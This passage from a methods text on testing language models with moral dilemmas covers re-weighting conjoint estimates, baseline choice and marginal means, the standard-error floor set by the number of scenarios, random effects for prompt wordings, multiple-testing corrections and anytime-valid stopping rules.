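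| Candidates for Congress | Effect of being a woman (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform profiles | −0.09 | −1.71 to 1.48 |
| Profiles like Republican legislators | −1.98 | −3.54 to −0.42 |
| Profiles like Democratic legislators | 5.69 | 4.13 to 7.25 |

The original near-zero effect had combined a disadvantage for women who resemble real Republicans with an advantage for women who resemble real Democrats. Party accounted for less than a fifth of the gap between the uniform and Democratic estimates. The rest came from many small interactions between gender and other features, such as defence policy, so splitting the uniform data by party would not have been enough. For presidential candidates, gender hardly interacted with other features, so the realistic weights made little difference.

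The last two rows are less certain than they look. De la Cuesta and colleagues got them by fitting a regression to the original answers and using it to simulate new experiments, to show what a better design could have achieved. When they re-weighted the original data directly, with both kinds of election combined, the intervals were about three times as wide and included zero for both parties.

A researcher who is still planning the experiment can draw the scenarios from the realistic distribution. As in textbook dilemmas, some features will then tend to occur together, so a plain comparison of averages would mix up their effects. The estimator corrects for this by giving more weight to scenarios whose level on the feature of interest is unusual given their other features. A convenient alternative is to draw the feature of interest uniformly and the others from the realistic distribution.

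Re-weighting old data requires more caution, because the regression may leave out an interaction that affects the verdict. Suppose the lexicographic model judged a uniform set in which half the groups were large. Half the pairs would tie on size, and legality would have an effect of 0.50. If 90% of real groups are large, 82% of real pairs tie ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$) and the true effect is 0.82. The regression that de la Cuesta and colleagues propose includes only two-way interactions, but the model's verdict depends on a three-way interaction between legality and the sizes of both groups, so the re-weighted estimate would stay at 0.50. They warn that their regression assumes no interactions of this order. A new experiment with 90% large groups would give the right answer without that assumption.

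### Which dilemmas are realistic

There is no list of moral dilemmas comparable to the list of members of Congress. A car's brake failure almost never forces a choice between exactly two groups of people whose ages and professions are known. Even with perfect records, a researcher would have to decide what to count. People mostly describe conflicts about family, work and money to chatbots, while the decisions where a model's mistake would do the most damage are rare. Weighting by frequency would give these rare cases almost no effect on the average, and weighting by possible harm would require a moral judgement before the experiment began.

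A hospital considering a model for its waiting list could build scenarios from past patients. The result would apply to that list, but it would not show how the model treats age in general, which is what papers on moral judgement usually claim to measure.

De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend that researchers who have no natural distribution to use try several that matter in theory. They did this with Peterson's experiment on how much voters favour their own party's candidates, which varied how much other information voters saw. They compared the case where voters see each of the other facts 20% of the time with the case where they see it 80%. For the crash dilemmas, a researcher could report the effect of legality with few ties and with many, or with small groups and large ones.

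The same approach shows how much the choice of scenarios could change a result. A weighted average always lies within the range of the effects it averages, so in the worked example the effect of saving more lives must be between 0.10 and 0.50 whatever the mix of harms. In the lexicographic model, the average effect of legality can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so a single figure provides very little information, and it is more honest to report the effect in ties and the effect elsewhere separately.

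### Baselines and marginal means

Two language models can be hard to compare even when they have judged identical scenarios, because every AMCE is a difference from a baseline level that the analyst chose. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) showed that this choice can change the size, the significance and even the sign of an apparent difference between groups of respondents, and the same applies to differences between language models.

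Suppose a dilemma describes each person as a doctor, a homeless person or a criminal, with equal probability, and two models save them at these invented rates:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor saved | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Homeless person saved | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Criminal saved | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Effect of doctor, compared with criminal | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Effect of doctor, compared with homeless person | 0.10 | 0.00 |

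Y seems to favour doctors more than X does when criminals are the baseline, but less when homeless people are. Both models save doctors equally often, so the apparent disagreement comes entirely from how often they save criminals and homeless people.

The first three rows of the table are *marginal means*, the average outcome at each level of a feature. Leeper and colleagues recommend reporting them to compare how favourably different groups of respondents view something, because they need no baseline. They also recommend an overall F-test, which checks whether letting all the effects differ between groups explains the answers significantly better than using the same effects for every group. The choice of baseline doesn't change the test's result.

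Within a single model, the baseline isn't a problem because, as Molitor and colleagues note, subtracting one effect from another compares any two levels without changing the baseline. But it can mislead a reader who compares two models' bars on a chart. For instance, the Moral Machine's estimates for single characters use an ordinary adult as the baseline. If a language model has a larger effect for girls on the same scale, it may be saving more girls or fewer adults.

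Marginal means are most useful for yes-or-no verdicts. If a feature raises one model's approval rate from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.70 to 0.90, both have an AMCE of 0.20, but only the second approves of most of the acts. In a forced choice between two groups that always differ on a two-level feature, marginal means add no information because the AMCE already determines both.

They also remain relative in any forced choice, since one profile can win only if another loses. Model Y's rate of 0.60 for homeless people partly reflects how often they were paired with criminals. If the experimenter dropped the criminals, only doctors and homeless people would remain, and the average rate across both groups would have to be 0.50, even if the model judged every remaining pair exactly as before.

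## How many scenarios and responses an estimate needs

A researcher can easily collect thousands of a language model's responses to one scenario, but these improve only the estimate of what the model does with that scenario. To learn what it does with dilemmas of that kind, the researcher needs more scenarios.

### What counts as an observation

In a survey of people, the respondents are a sample from a population. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so analysts *cluster* the standard errors by person, treating different people as independent but not the answers of the same person. The survey about asylum seekers that Molitor and colleagues reanalysed has 180,210 rows of data but only 18,021 independent respondents.

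A study of one model has one respondent, and asking the model again in a fresh session draws another answer from the same distribution. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that such draws may be independent of each other, but warns that treating them as separate participants inflates the sample size. Repeated answers from a model also vary less than people's answers do. In *CogGym* (2026), they showed 72% of the human variation for GPT-5.2 and 10% for Claude Opus.

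The researcher samples scenarios. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) distinguishes the unit of observation, which is a single response, from the experimental unit, which is the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently. For a feature's average effect on one model's verdicts, the experimental unit is normally the scenario, together with all its versions and repeated answers.

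### The floor on the standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty in a model's test score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. The same split works for the effect of a feature. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the feature's effect across scenarios, $N$ the number of scenarios, and $R$ the number of responses to each of a scenario's two versions. If the model approves with probability $p_0$ without the feature and $p_1$ with it, the standard error of the average effect is

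$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{\overline{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}}{NR}},$$

where the bar means an average over scenarios. Increasing $R$ shrinks only the second term. The first sets a floor of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, which no number of responses can lower.

Take $\sigma = 0.30$. The average under the bar can't exceed 0.5, and using that value gives:

| Scenarios | Responses per version | Total responses | Standard error |
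|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.243 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.097 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.0095 |

With ten scenarios, the number people judged in OffTheRails, the 95% interval extends about 0.21 either way even after 20,000 responses, so the researcher could not distinguish an average effect of 0.20 from zero. Treating all 20,000 responses as independent would give a standard error of 0.007, which is about 13 times too small.

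*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) used 10,500 responses per model from three scenarios. That is plenty for describing how a model handles those three. But if a feature's effect varied across scenarios as much as in the table, an estimate of its average effect from three scenarios would have a standard error of at least 0.17.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of repetition by giving 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each under two prompts. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, so repetition had little randomness to remove. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. These figures are for pass rates at a low temperature, and the gain would be larger for moral dilemmas on which a model gives each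 verdict about half the time.

Zhou and colleagues also show that the right interval depends on whether the estimate is meant to cover new problems or only the ones tested. Treating every run as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems, but about twice as wide as they should be for the same 99 problems. If a hospital cares only about 50 particular cases, the differences between those cases are not a source of error, and repeated responses to each case can make the estimate as precise as the hospital needs.

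Collecting several responses per version is also worthwhile when scenarios are expensive. If writing and checking a scenario costs $c$ times as much as one pair of responses, the best number of responses per version in the example above is $\sqrt{0.5\,c/\sigma^2}$, according to a formula from Zhou and colleagues. At $c = 100$, this is about 24. With 10 responses per version, a study needs about 440 scenarios to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.05, according to Miller's sample-size formula. Unlimited responses would reduce that only to about 283.

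Setting the temperature to zero reduces randomness without requiring more responses, but it also changes the quantity being measured. If the model always gives its most likely answer, a rise in the probability of approval from 0.45 to 0.55 is measured as an effect of 1, and a rise from 0.60 to 0.90 as an effect of 0. Miller advises against this setting unless the researcher wants to study the model at that temperature. If the model answers in a single token and the provider reveals the token probabilities, using them directly removes the randomness without this distortion.

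### Scenarios and wordings as random effects

Psychologists had this problem long before language models. In 1973, Clark criticised psycholinguists for testing many people on a short list of words and drawing conclusions about the whole language. Their statistics accounted for variation between people but not between words. Simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson) found that standard tests could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) makes the same criticism of experiments that use photographs of Black and white people to study attitudes to race, because a result might come from the particular faces in the photographs.

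Their remedy is to treat the stimuli as *random effects*, meaning a sample from a larger set, just like the participants. For a language model, the stimuli are the scenarios and the wordings of the prompt. Tamkin and colleagues' mixed-effects model already let the baseline and the effects vary between decisions. Letting them vary between wordings as well, with $x$ equal to 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise, gives response $r$ to scenario $i$ in wording $w$ as

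$$y_{iwr} = (\beta_0 + a_i + b_w) + (\beta + u_i + v_w)\,x + \varepsilon_{iwr}.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_w$ shift overall approval, $u_i$ and $v_w$ shift the feature's effect, and $\beta$ is the average effect. With $N$ scenarios, each presented in all $W$ wordings, the floor on its standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_u^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{W}}.$$

Suppose the effect varies across wordings with a standard deviation $\sigma_v$ of 0.10. A study with 1,000 scenarios and one wording then has a standard error of 0.10 for conclusions about wordings in general, not 0.0095. Using ten wordings reduces it to 0.033. A study with one wording can't estimate $\sigma_v$, so its results can't show that 0.0095 is too small.

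The terms $u_i$ and $v_w$ are easy to leave out, but Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) warn that including only $a_i$ and its equivalents can produce "catastrophically inflated" false-positive rates, because the analysis then treats the effect as the same for every stimulus. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), which studied how group deliberation changes models' verdicts on moral dilemmas, compared three sets of random effects. All three let overall approval vary by dilemma, but none let the effect of deliberation vary, so the analysis may understate the uncertainty about new dilemmas.

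When every scenario has matched versions, the researcher can avoid this mistake more simply by calculating one effect per scenario, averaging the effects, and using their spread to calculate the standard error. With few scenarios, the interval should use the *t* distribution, as the ten-scenario interval above does. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for ordinary clustered standard errors, which tend to be too small with fewer clusters.

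The methods blog Data Colada objects that the literature on sampling stimuli gives too little guidance on how to choose them and implicitly treats any set as a random sample. This objection is serious for generated dilemmas, because they can all share the same confound. If every omission story adds a second person, as Noor's does, then a thousand such stories give a very precise estimate of the combined effect of the omission and the second person, rather than the effect of the omission alone.

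### What the interval covers

If a study tests one model version on 1,000 randomly generated scenarios with one prompt wording, its 95% interval is for the average effect over all the scenarios the generator could have produced, for that version and wording. The interval includes the uncertainty from sampling scenarios, but not the variation between prompt wordings.

*Measured or Real?* (2026) tested models on 2,365 school science questions in 32 formats. Adding two worked examples to the prompt lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 10, 11 and 12 percentage points in three of the four wordings, and by 51 points in the other. With that many questions, the 95% interval for each drop extends at most 3 points either way. Someone who had tried only the first three wordings would have had three precise, similar estimates and no reason to expect a much larger drop in the fourth.

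Comparisons between models may be more stable. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models choices between cultural values and found that the models' ranking stayed mostly the same across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even when their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. But a ranking can stay the same while the size of a feature's effect changes.

The interval also doesn't cover other kinds of dilemma. Xu and colleagues' 13,122 driving scenarios all use the same story about failed brakes, so for a claim about moral dilemmas in general they are a sample of one. The interval doesn't cover the next version of the model either, as the reversal between two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash showed. Testing more models helps, but *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that models are not independent, so ten models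 from two companies are weaker evidence about models in general than ten independent models would be.

### Many estimates at once

Ahmad and Takemoto's study of 52 models estimated nine effects for each, or 468 in total. If every true effect were zero, about 23 of the estimates would still be expected to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Correlation between the estimates doesn't change this expected number, but it makes the actual number less predictable.

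The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 468 tests, each needs a p-value below 0.0001, which means an estimate nearly 3.9 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it can miss real effects. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict and is designed to limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank / 468, and counts that result and all those before it as significant.

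Lin recommends choosing a few main comparisons before collecting the data, correcting those strictly for multiple testing, and labelling everything else exploratory. Researchers should also disclose the prompts they tried and abandoned, because each was another chance to find an effect. Disclosure matters more with models than with people, since trying another prompt takes almost no effort.

In very large samples, a bigger problem is that trivial effects become statistically significant, including those caused by small flaws in the design. Oh and Demberg's replication had 8,342 scenarios comparing a larger group with a smaller one, which gives a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{8342} = 0.011$. Because "Case 1" saved the larger group in three quarters of them, a model that picked "Case 1" 55% of the time, regardless of what the case described, would show an effect of 0.05, more than four standard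 errors from zero. The size of an effect therefore matters more than its p-value, and effects this small are worth interpreting only if the researcher has ruled out biases of the same size.

### Stopping when the result looks clear

Checking the results during data collection and stopping once they are significant also produces false positives. Estimates based on little data fluctuate, and each check is another chance to mistake a fluctuation for an effect. Molitor and colleagues simulated conjoint experiments in which no feature had any effect. They ran an ordinary test after 100 respondents and again after every 10 more, up to 2,500. By the end, about 35% of the experiments had produced at least one significant result for the effect being tracked, instead of the 5% expected from a single test.

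*Anytime-valid inference* lets a researcher check the results repeatedly as responses arrive. It works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the effect is zero. A gambler starts with one pound and bets only at odds that give no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. If it is true, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 pounds is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. The statistical version of the gambler's money is called an *e-process*. A researcher who rejects the hypothesis as soon as the e-process reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false positive. The researcher can also run this test for every possible effect size. The sizes not yet rejected form a *confidence sequence*, an interval that remains valid at every check.

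Molitor and colleagues build the e-process from the usual regression estimate and its clustered standard error. Its guarantee against false positives is approximate and improves as the sample grows, but in their simulations the false positive rate stayed below 5%.

Intervals that let a study stop early when an effect is large are wider than ordinary ones. At the end of the asylum study, the formula multiplies the standard error by about 3.04 instead of 1.96, which makes the intervals 55% wider. Matching the width of an ordinary interval would take about 2.4 times as many respondents. With the wider intervals, 20 of the study's 27 effects were distinguishable from zero, compared with 24 using ordinary intervals. The effect of an applicant's reason for migrating was clear after about 400 of the 18,021 respondents, while the effect of coming from Syria took about 5,800. If the true effect is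 twice as large as the one the researchers planned for, the study needs close to 65% fewer respondents than planned, on average.

Some of the method's assumptions fit a language model well. Verdicts coded as 0 or 1 are bounded, as the method requires, and the researcher can limit the number of versions and responses per scenario. Before looking at any results, the researcher can also fix the method's tuning value, which determines the sample size at which the interval is most precise.

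The main difficulty is the assumption that the clusters are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Each cluster is a person in a survey, but for a model it should be a newly drawn scenario with all its versions and responses. If the researcher reuses the same ten scenarios and counts each response as a cluster, the guarantee applies only to those ten. The assumption also fails if the scenarios arrive sorted by topic, if a language model writes each story to differ from the previous ones, or if the provider updates the tested model partway through. A researcher who rewrites the prompt after seeing early results has to start again.

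In studies of models, it is usually easy enough to collect a large fixed sample that early stopping is unnecessary. Early stopping is more useful when people have to check every scenario or each answer requires a lot of computation. Molitor and colleagues also describe a rule for stopping when the interval is narrow enough, whether or not it includes zero. This rule suits moral verdicts better than stopping at significance because it can also establish that an effect is close to zero.
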